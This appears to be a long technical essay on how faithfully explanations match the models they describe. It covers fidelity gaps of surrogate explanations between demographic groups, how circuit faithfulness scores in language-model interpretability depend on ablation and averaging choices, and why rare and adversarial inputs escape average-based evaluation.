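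People also use surrogates to check whether a model treats groups fairly, which makes the direction of the surrogate's mistakes important. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 50% of another, and a surrogate matches it on every case in the first group but disagrees on 10% of cases in the second. If every disagreement turns a denial into an approval, the surrogate approves 60% of both groups, and the model's 10-point gap disappears. If half the disagreements go each way, the surrogate shows the gap correctly. Each group's agreement rate is the same in both scenarios, so reporting the rates separately would not reveal the problem. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the surrogate misstates the approval gap by exactly the difference between the two groups' average signed errors.

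### What causes the gaps, and what reduces them

Collecting more data about a smaller group may do little to improve the explanations for that group. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, tested a shortage of data and other possible causes of fidelity gaps between groups, using LIME on simulated data. Varying the smaller group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% never produced a gap above 1.6 points, but the gap reached 27.6 points when the inputs related to the outcome differently in the two groups. In the Adult data, a gap of 4.6 to 7.8 points between men and women remained even when the model's training data contained equal numbers of each.

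Balagopalan and colleagues tried several remedies. For LIME, they fitted each formula once, found the altered copies it got wrong, and fitted it again with those copies repeated. This resembles VIPER's resampling, except that VIPER gives extra weight to cases where a mistake would do the most harm, rather than to past mistakes. With neural networks, the gaps shrank on three of the four datasets, but some gaps of one or two points remained. For decision trees, they repeated examples from smaller groups until all groups were equally common. This mostly didn't help, and in one case it made the gap much larger.

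Changing the model itself reduced the measured gap more. Training the LSAC network to give the racial groups more similar pass predictions cut the decision tree's average gap from 7.4 points to 0.8. Models trained only on features unrelated to race had no gap, but only because they predicted the same result for everyone, which left nothing to explain.

To estimate the harm, a simulation modeled a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. The simulation suggests that, with 60,000 applicants a year, the gaps would cause more than 200 wrong decisions. This number is only a rough guide because the assumptions about how explanations sway people came from studies of a different task.

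### Later results

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) extended the question to text. They applied six explanation methods to five language models and compared the quality of explanations for sentences about men and sentences about women. Of 5,040 combinations of settings, 72.4% showed a significant difference in quality, and 54.8% showed a difference of more than trivial size. Differences remained common even when they trained models from scratch on sentence pairs that differed only in gendered words.

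These percentages overstate the problem for fidelity because they include measures of how complicated and how stable an explanation is, and because in two of the datasets the model's only task was to identify gender. On criminal records converted to text, which is closer to a real use, the standard fidelity measures differed significantly in 63% of runs, and two gentler versions did so in fewer than 40%.

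The newest evidence comes from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), which had five language models turn SHAP's numbers into letters explaining unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and law school to the people affected. In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, apparently relying on an assumption that employers prefer more experience. Because 53% of the women but only 26% of the men had one to five years of experience, its letters gave the correct direction of the most important feature's effect for 37% of women and 70% of men.

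The mistake had nothing to do with gender as such, so hiding gender from the language model would not prevent it. Better models avoided the mistake. Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant gaps in faithfulness, none of which came from the two most faithful models. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a surrogate has 99% agreement overall, its agreement can't fall below 90% for a group that makes up a tenth of the cases.

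### Rudin's case for abandoning surrogates

Rudin goes further, arguing that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models simple enough to read directly. She points out that a surrogate that agrees with its model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. If nobody knows which explanations are wrong, nobody can trust any particular explanation, or the model it is supposed to justify.

Rudin argues that when data has meaningful features, simple models are usually not much less accurate than complex ones. In records from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors. Rudin proposes banning complex models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a complex model to report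 how accurate interpretable ones are.

Part of the argument depends on not knowing which tenth of the explanations are wrong. A lender can often find out by running the model and the surrogate on the same application, and can withhold the explanation if their decisions differ. In the opening example, though, this would leave 23% of the smaller group without an explanation, compared with 3% of the larger group. The check would also miss explanations that match the model's decision but give the wrong reasons for it, as in Rudin's example of a rule about race.

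Another reply is that imperfect explanations can still help. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, yet colleagues rely on them. They cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image that influenced it. That is good evidence against rejecting all imperfect explanations, but the gain is an average, which can hide differences between groups of patients. Dai and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the patient's hospital. If the explanations reveal this for men but not for women, doctors will overrule the model's mistakes only for men.

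Hatherley and colleagues also compare surrogates to scientific idealisations, which are false but useful. The comparison is partly fair, but a physicist who ignores friction usually knows when that is safe. Users of a surrogate also need to know when it is safe to rely on it, and they can't learn that from an overall agreement rate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly defends such explanations only when they come with clear limits and testing.

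Interpretable models may also be unavailable for some tasks. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen ask what to do if explanations of complex models don't work and interpretable models don't scale, and they consider this question more urgent as large general-purpose models spread. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful features, where the case for replacing complex models with interpretable ones is strongest. Lending and parole decisions often use such data.

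All these defences assume that whoever provides the explanation wants it to be accurate. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that when a company's interests conflict with those of the person affected, the company can choose among many possible explanations without being detected.

### Three ways to protect a small group

An evaluator who keeps using surrogates could weight mistakes by cost, report fidelity for each group, or require a minimum fidelity for every group. These approaches can favour different surrogates. Suppose the lender compares the surrogate from the opening example, whose fidelity differs between the groups, with one whose fidelity is the same for both. A mistake about someone in the larger group costs $100.

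| | Uneven surrogate | Even surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, larger group (900 people) | 97% | 90% |
| Agreement, smaller group (100 people) | 77% | 90% |
| Agreement overall | 95% | 90% |
| Total cost if a mistake in the smaller group costs $10 | $2,930 | $9,100 |
| Total cost if it costs $100 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost if it costs $1,000 | $25,700 | $19,000 |

**Weighting by cost** favours the uneven surrogate until a mistake in the smaller group costs about $485, nearly five times as much as one in the larger group. This is because the even surrogate makes 13 fewer mistakes in the smaller group but 63 more in the larger one. Cost weights therefore protect a small group only if its mistakes are expensive enough to make up for its small size.

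How much each mistake should count is open to dispute. If the lender counts money, a mistake about a $200,000 mortgage may count 100 times as much as one about a $2,000 loan, even if the small loan matters just as much to a poorer applicant. A lender who won't value people differently could give every mistake the same weight, but then the score is the agreement rate again, which favours the uneven surrogate.

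**Reporting fidelity for each group** avoids having to decide how much each mistake matters. It shows the lender that one surrogate scores 97% and 77% and the other 90% and 90%, but doesn't settle which to use. It also depends on which groups the evaluator checks. Suppose young men, young women, older men and older women each make up a quarter of the applicants. A surrogate could agree with the model on all young men and older women but only 90% of young women and older men. Separate reports by sex and by age would show 95% for every group.

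Balagopalan and colleagues did not test combined groups because the samples would have been too small. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe their own measure for such groups. It pulls unreliable estimates for small groups towards more typical values and gives extra weight to the worst results.

Requiring a minimum, say 85% agreement in every group, rules out the uneven surrogate. This protects the smaller group even when nobody can agree on what a mistake costs, but it can cause more harm than it prevents. If each mistake in the smaller group costs $10, the lender accepts $6,300 of extra harm to the larger group to prevent $130 of harm to the smaller one.

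The minimum should apply to each group's fidelity, not to the gap between groups. A surrogate that agreed with the model on 75% of cases in each group would have no gap, but it would agree with the model less often for every group than the uneven surrogate does. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this problem, which is to choose the explanation whose lowest group fidelity is highest. If no surrogate reaches the minimum, the lender has a specific reason to use an interpretable model instead, as Rudin proposes.

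A minimum agreement rate for each group still counts every mistake within a group equally. The lender could instead limit the average cost per person in each group. If mistakes in the smaller group cost $10 each, the uneven surrogate costs $3.00 per person in the larger group and $2.30 in the smaller one. The smaller group is then no longer worse off, despite its 77% agreement, so a limit on costs might protect the larger group instead.

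## What do circuit faithfulness scores count as a disagreement?

A decision tree or a linear formula gives outputs by itself, so an evaluator can compare it directly with the model. A circuit is only part of a network, so it gives no output until the evaluator chooses what replaces the rest. That choice and the scoring method both affect which errors count as disagreements.

### The indirect object circuit

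The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 *attention heads*, components that move information from earlier words to later ones. When GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified 26 heads that do most of this work in three steps:

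1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. The remaining heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. The *logit difference* is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to making the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the average by 0.46, to about 3.10, which corresponds to about 22 times as likely. The circuit therefore recovered 87% of the logit difference.

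Wang and colleagues got this result from the 26 heads while keeping the network's other main components, its MLP layers, running. The network can't do the task without those layers.

The score also doesn't measure whether a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues removed the main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without these backups came within 0.1 of the network's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. It also lacked two heads that lower the right name's logit, which may be why it scored so well. Its incompleteness became clear only when the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the network and compared the two again. The 26-head circuit did better on most of these tests, but a targeted search found removals that made it differ from the network by up to 3.09, almost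 as much as the original logit difference.

### What to put in place of the rest

There are three common ways to ablate a component:

- **Zero ablation** replaces its output with zeros.
- **Mean ablation** replaces its output with an average over many prompts.
- **Resample ablation** replaces its output with the output it gave on a different prompt.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These averages still carry the information that a name should come next, but not which name, while zeros carry neither. A circuit tested with zero ablation therefore has to compute both that a name comes next and which name it is, while one tested with mean ablation only has to compute which name.

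Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny network, built from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit doesn't need the connection.

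This had already led to an unfair comparison. Earlier researchers graded three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit required under zero ablation, although the methods used or approximated resample ablation. All three seemed to miss part of that circuit. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to individual connections and graded them against the resample-ablation circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

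### Six choices in one test

Miller and colleagues list six choices that an evaluator has to make:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the network | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features |
| What to ablate | Whole components, single connections or entire paths |
| What to put in its place | Zeros, an average, values from another prompt or noise |
| Where in the sentence | Every position or only some |
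| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered prompt |
| Which part of the network | The circuit or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then retested the indirect object circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they also ablated only at the sentence positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, even though this test matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position lowered the scores further. The score was higher when the giver's name came first in the sentence rather than second, and it rose with the number of sentences in the average.

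A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the network does, not that it matches the network especially well. A score below 0% means that the circuit prefers the wrong name.

Cutting individual connections raised the score, even though it removes more of the network than cutting only the heads outside the circuit. One possible reason is that some of the lost connections had been pushing the model away from the right name.

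The choice of ablation also mattered for a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation, a network with every component ablated names the right sport about a third of the time, the same as guessing. Resample ablation inserts values from an athlete who plays a different sport. This pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to find where the network recalls the fact.

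### A perfect average from two bad matches

Suppose an evaluator tests a circuit on two prompts:

| | Network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 7.2 | 180% |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The circuit misses by 3.2 on both prompts and gets a perfect score, because one error is too high and the other too low.

Value gaps can cancel in the same way, but their total is meaningful because it equals the reward the surrogate loses. The total here has no such meaning, because the circuit's overconfidence on the first prompt doesn't help someone who relies on it to explain the second.

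The score also depends on whether the evaluator averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the network's logit differences are 1 and 5, and the circuit again recovers 180% of the first and 20% of the second, giving 1.8 and 1. The average of the two percentages is still 100%. But if the evaluator averages the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit's average is 1.4 and the network's is 3, so the score is 47%.

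The second method weights each prompt's percentage by the network's own logit difference, so the second prompt counts five times as much as the first. Prompts with a logit difference near zero count least, although a small error is most likely to change the network's answer on those prompts.

In the real data, averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher score than averaging the logit differences before computing a percentage. Scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

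### Three scores, three kinds of error

Other evaluators measure whether the circuit and the network give the same top answer, or the KL divergence between their probabilities. Suppose there are only three possible next words:

| | Network | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Probability of "John" | 10% | 5% | 28% |
| Probability of "the" | 30% | 65% | 30% |
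| Logit difference recovered | | 100% | 23% |
| Same top answer as the network | | No | Yes |
| KL divergence | | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Circuit A has a perfect logit difference score because "Mary" is still six times as likely as "John". The score depends only on those two words, so it doesn't reflect that the circuit now outputs "the". Circuit B does better on the other two scores.

Comparing only two names affects how accurate GPT-2 small itself appears. The model ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gets 79.7% of such prompts right, a lower figure presumably because any word other than the right name counts as a mistake.

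The agreement rate is how often the circuit and the model give the same top answer. As with the loan decisions, a tiny error that reverses a near-tie counts as a disagreement, but a large error that leaves the top answer unchanged does not.

KL divergence covers every word and can't be negative, so errors on different prompts don't cancel. It grows large when a word has a high probability in the network but a very low one in the circuit. In the two-prompt example, the logit errors are equal in size. Counting only the two names, the KL divergence is 0.04 for the first prompt, where the circuit is more confident than the network, and 0.30 for the second, where it is less confident.

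None of these scores reflects how much harm an error would do. A wrong name counts the same in a story about a shop as in a note about who has taken a medicine, if the probabilities are the same. An evaluator could give the medicine prompt more weight, but would have to decide how much.

### Are the extreme scores a problem?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the most extreme scores are mostly harmless. A recovery percentage is the circuit's effect divided by the network's, so when the network's effect is close to zero, a small error can produce an enormous percentage. If the network's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.5, the circuit recovers 5,000%, but the error is only 0.49, much smaller than either error in the two-prompt example.

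They tested this on GPT-2 small and another small model, using three tasks. Relative scores tended to be worst on prompts where the network had a small effect, but absolute errors were larger where its effect was larger. The scores varied widely even with a separate circuit for each prompt, so fitting one circuit to many prompts wasn't the only cause. For one prompt about verb agreement, the relative error was 0.27 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 when they added more.

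This is a good explanation of the scores in the tens of thousands of percent, but a less convincing reason not to worry about single prompts. If the network's logit difference is 0.1 and the circuit's is −0.1, the error is tiny but the answer changes, just as a small error near a lender's cut-off can turn a denial into an approval. A near-zero denominator also doesn't explain a circuit that recovers only 20% of a large logit difference.

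### Different circuits, same behaviour

The circuit itself can change with the prompts that researchers use to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied three language models on three tasks. They drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and used each resample to find a circuit. On average, two circuits from the same model and task shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either one, and a circuit's answers differed from the full model's on 44% of inputs.

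Rephrasing the prompts produced more similar circuits, with an overlap of 80% and an error rate of 15%. But the rephrasing test didn't include verb agreement. Circuits for that task had error rates of around 75% in one of the models, so leaving it out may explain part of the improvement.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an overlap of 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that this treats all connections as equally important, and that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core. An agreement rate has the same problem because it treats all outputs as equally important.

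Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found such a core. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They used words at five levels of frequency and ran each extraction three times. In the largest model, two circuits for equally common words shared only about 39% of their connections, yet circuits from one extraction worked about as well on another extraction's test data as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared at three or more of the five frequency levels provided nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

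Wu and colleagues also found that different sentence patterns produce different circuits, sometimes with almost no overlap, and concluded that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. Low overlap alone doesn't establish this, because different connections can do the same job. But they do give one case in which the circuits clearly behaved differently. An intervention based on a circuit from one prompt was meant to encourage plural verbs, but it encouraged singular verbs on another prompt.

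Bayat Makou and colleagues also show how a lenient test can make an incomplete circuit look complete. Suppose a head sends its output to 100 later components, and the circuit includes only two of those connections. An *edge-level* test keeps those two and ablates the other 98, while the more lenient *source-level* test keeps all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit.

They ran both tests on the connections that appeared in all five conditions. In the largest model, this core was correct about 12% of the time at the edge level and about 97% at the source level. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 percentage points. The source-level test may be reasonable if someone claims only that certain heads matter. But if the claim is about particular connections, the source-level score also reflects many connections that the claim leaves out.

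### When the score prefers the worse circuit

People also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, so the scores may be useful even if their exact values mean little, as long as they rank the circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026).

The test compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components or connections, so neither had an advantage in size. It calculated each circuit's faithfulness from the KL divergence on 100 prompts and measured its behaviour on 100 different prompts, usually by the agreement rate. For a task about comparing years, it instead counted how often the circuit's answer was a later year than the one in the prompt. A pair was misranked if the circuit with better faithfulness had worse behaviour.

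The circuits came from four automatic methods, each of which Geng and colleagues ran 30 times per task. These are the results for four tasks in ordinary language models, including indirect objects:

| Method | Misranked pairs, resample ablation | Average shortfall in behaviour | Misranked pairs, zero ablation | Average shortfall in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
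| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The shortfall is how much worse the preferred circuit behaved in the misranked pairs. With resample ablation it was one or two points, or about one or two prompts in 100. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance differences between the two sets of prompts. The rates for zero ablation are much higher, but the test of behaviour always used resample ablation, so the circuit had to work under somewhat different conditions in the two measurements.

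Larger failures occurred in another experiment, where Geng and colleagues made pairs by swapping parts of published circuits for other parts of the network. Resample ablation misranked 2,879 pairs on the same four tasks, and in 333 of them the circuit it ranked higher was at least 5 points worse.

"Worse" here mostly means a lower agreement rate, and that choice of measure is open to dispute. Suppose one circuit turns a few 51% probabilities into 49% and is otherwise perfect, while another gives all the same answers as the network but reduces its confidence from 99% to 55%. The first circuit scores better on KL divergence, and the second scores better on agreement rate. The first is the better choice for someone who wants to know when the network is confident.

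That objection can't easily explain all the results, because Geng and colleagues also tried scores based on logits and on the probabilities of right and wrong answers. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons of the automatically found circuits (8.5%), the circuit with worse behaviour scored better on all three measures. In 144 of those, its behaviour was worse by at least 5 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the ablation itself. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's parts normally receive from the rest of the network, which changes how those parts work. This may disrupt one circuit less than another even if the less disrupted circuit doesn't match the network better. The researchers tested this by selecting 100 misranked pairs and restoring some of the network's original signals. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of the pairs, restoring about 5% of the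 available groups of connections was enough.

The search tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and counted as a success if any set worked on both groups of prompts. The replaced signals probably affect rankings, but the evidence would be stronger if the same search rarely reversed correct rankings, because 50 attempts might be enough to reverse many of those too.

### Replacement models and their error terms

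Ameisen and colleagues put readable parts into their network instead of ablating it. These parts are built from learned *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable ideas. The replacement for the MLP layers represents each layer's output as a combination of a few features.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes two ways to use these features. A *full* replacement model uses the reconstructed outputs throughout. This version matched the original model's most likely next word on 50% of the harder prompts that Ameisen and colleagues kept. A *local* replacement model adds back the difference between the original and reconstructed outputs, so it reproduces the original outputs exactly on the prompt under study.

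The local model's perfect match is therefore no evidence that the features explain the answer, just as SHAP's guaranteed match with a model's score is no evidence that its explanation is good. The disagreement is now inside the explanation, in the terms the researchers added back, which the resulting diagrams show as *error nodes*. The software package *circuit-tracer* calculates how strongly each error node, feature and input word directly affects the others and the output.

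An evaluator can then ask how much of the answer depends on error nodes. Suppose features contribute 6 units to a word's logit and error nodes contribute 2, so a quarter of the total comes from something the explanation doesn't describe. Whether that quarter matters depends on the prompt. The error nodes are enough to decide the answer if the next most likely word is 1 unit behind, but not if it is 5 units behind.

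Small error terms still don't guarantee that the features describe the network's actual steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the kind of replacement that Ameisen and colleagues use. The paper's toy network computes logical functions in several steps, but the replacement could reproduce its behaviour as a sum of one-step calculations. The usual preference for few features can encourage this, because the one-step calculations may need fewer features. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

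### Turning error into lost compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tried to express a replacement's error in units that are easier to interpret. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal activity using a small number of features at a time. They then replaced the layer's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-4 became at predicting text.

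One common score compares this damage with the damage from zero ablation. Suppose a model's average prediction loss is 2, zero ablation raises it to 12, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.18. The reconstruction then recovers 98.2% of the loss:

**(12 − 2.18) / (12 − 2) = 98.2%**

That score looks nearly perfect mainly because zero ablation raises the loss so much. If the baseline had raised the loss only to 3, the same reconstruction would have scored 82%.

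GPT-4's actual score by this measure was 98.2%. Gao and colleagues instead asked how much computation it would take to train a model that predicted text as badly as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction, and found that it would take 10% of the computation used for GPT-4. Both figures describe the same error. They differ so much partly because language models improve slowly as training computation increases, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training computation.

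Lost compute is more informative than a percentage of an arbitrary baseline because developers know roughly what training costs. If compute were the only expense, a $50 million model with this reconstruction inserted would predict text about as well as a $5 million model.

But this figure measures what it would take to train a model with the same average loss, not how harmful the mistakes are. The average gives the loss on a comma the same weight as the loss on a drug dose. A reconstruction that made every prediction slightly worse could therefore get the same figure as one that was nearly perfect on most text but useless on medical questions.

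## What happens on rare inputs?

A fidelity score can only reflect the inputs an evaluator tests. Suppose a surrogate matches a driving policy everywhere except in one state, which comes up once in 10,000 decisions, and the error there costs 10,000 units. The expected cost is 1 unit per decision. An evaluator who tests decisions at random could easily miss it:

| Random tests | Chance of never seeing the state | Standard error of the estimated cost |
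|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 74% | 1.83 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 0.10 |

The 74% in the first row is 0.9999 raised to the power of 3,000. Weighting errors by severity doesn't help an evaluator who never sees the state, because a weight of 10,000 multiplied by zero occurrences is zero. VIPER's resampling has the same limit, since it can only repeat states that an earlier policy visited.

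Even 30,000 tests give only a rough estimate of the cost. The state turns up three times on average, but there is a 15% chance that it turns up once, which gives an estimate of 0.33, and an 8% chance that it turns up six or more times, which gives an estimate of 2 or higher. The agreement rate is much easier to measure. It is 99.99% here, and an estimate from a few thousand tests would almost always be within a tenth of a percentage point of that. Weighting a score by cost makes it more relevant, but also makes it depend on a handful of cases.

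Finding no errors in testing doesn't rule out rare ones. If n random tests turn up no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If each error causes a loss of 10,000 units, that rate means an average loss of 10 units per decision.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a carmaker for whom one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably sure it was worth deploying. The researchers had a milder version of this problem with simulated humanoids they trained to stand without falling. A typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. For a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, they would have needed more than 300,000 random episodes,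 more than they used for training.

### Circuits at their worst

Average scores hide bad cases in circuits too. To find such cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*: the indirect object circuit, one that completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and one that names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For each circuit, they took 1,000 prompts and 1,000 altered prompts, which supplied the replacement values for resample ablation. They measured the KL divergence between the network's output and the circuit's on all one million combinations.

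They had mixed the prompts more freely than the original tests did. In the original test of the indirect object circuit, the altered sentence kept the same place and object and changed only the names. Here a sentence about a necklace in a restaurant could receive values from one about a drink in a garden. They repeated the measurement with the original pairing, and the results were very different:

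| Circuit | Mean, free mixing | Maximum, free mixing | Mean, original pairing | Maximum, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

For scale, if the network is certain of a word and the circuit gives that word a probability of one in two million, the divergence is about 14.5.

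uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free mixing on the grounds that the published explanation of the indirect object circuit doesn't mention places or objects, so changing them shouldn't matter. That is a fair test of the explanation, but the high average partly reflects a harder task than the one the circuit's discoverers set. The case for looking at the worst inputs doesn't depend on it. With the original pairing, the indirect object circuit's mean is almost nine times lower, but its maximum is only 40% lower. The worst case is then 15 times the mean, compared with about 3 times under free mixing, so the average is an even poorer guide to it.

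The worst prompt under free mixing was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The network's top answer was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them". The circuit made a more serious mistake with the original pairing. In all ten of the worst cases listed, its top answer was the giver of the object instead of the recipient.

Many of the worst prompts under free mixing involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Grouping all the prompts by object supported this, though prompts with some other objects also did badly. The ten worst cases are weaker evidence than they look, because four use the same sentence about Erica, Justin and a kiss, and four others involve a basketball. In all ten, someone with a typically male name gives something to someone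 with a typically female name, and the altered sentence contains only typically male names. The parts outside the circuit might therefore be responding to gender as well as romance, or to gender alone.

The later-year circuit was the most robust, giving the same top answer as the network even in its ten worst cases. It did worst on those cases because only five two-digit endings are possible after 1694, while the altered prompts all end in 01, which allows almost any ending.

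### How far a percentile can be trusted

The largest divergence in a sample only shows that the true maximum is at least that large. A high percentile is easier to estimate, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a bound that works for any distribution of errors. Suppose an evaluator wants a number that is probably at least as high as the true 99th percentile. They sort n independent results from smallest to largest and, as a safety margin, take the value 99.5% of the way up instead of 99%. This value is too low only if at least 99.5% of the results fell below the true 99th percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of that.

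| Percentile | Safety margin | Confidence | Independent tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 1 point | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 0.5 points | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99th | 0.5 points | 99% | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 0.05 points | 99.9% | 31,236 |

In the second row, the evaluator would use the sixth-largest of the 1,049 results.

The million combinations aren't a million independent tests, because they reuse the same 1,000 prompts and 1,000 altered prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest the cautious choice of treating them as 1,000. This gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile with the same margin, but leaves the 99.99th percentile very uncertain. For the driving surrogate, even an exact 99.9th percentile wouldn't help, because the state where disagreement matters occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 inputs. To be 95% confident that the largest result is at least as high as the 99.99th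 percentile, an evaluator would need about 30,000 independent tests, the same number needed to see that state at least once with the same confidence.

### Inputs that the test leaves out

More tests help only if the test distribution can include the inputs where a disagreement would do harm. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied inputs that could not appear in the test distribution. They trained small language models to close brackets in the right order, using 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then took the information that one attention head uses to decide which earlier brackets to attend to and reduced it to as few as four dimensions.

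The simplified model and the original made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training data that were filled in with different kinds of bracket. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often differed from it. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how accurate the original is on new patterns.

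A different simplification would instead have made the original model look more capable than it was. It made the head attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, and it matched the original well except when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were largest for words that had already appeared in the code. When they simplified one head that seems to help copy such words, the model's predictions stayed the same 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so new inputs don't always produce one.

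One likely reason for the gaps is that the researchers chose the four dimensions using 1,000 training sequences. This method leaves out features that vary little in those sequences, even if the model relies on them on other inputs. Using more varied data might help, but only for the kinds of variation that someone thought to include.

Circuits can also fail on close variants of the task they were found on. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect object sentences. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three language models and tested it on related variants. Here, a circuit works on another variant if it scores about as well as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise. Of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the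 other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

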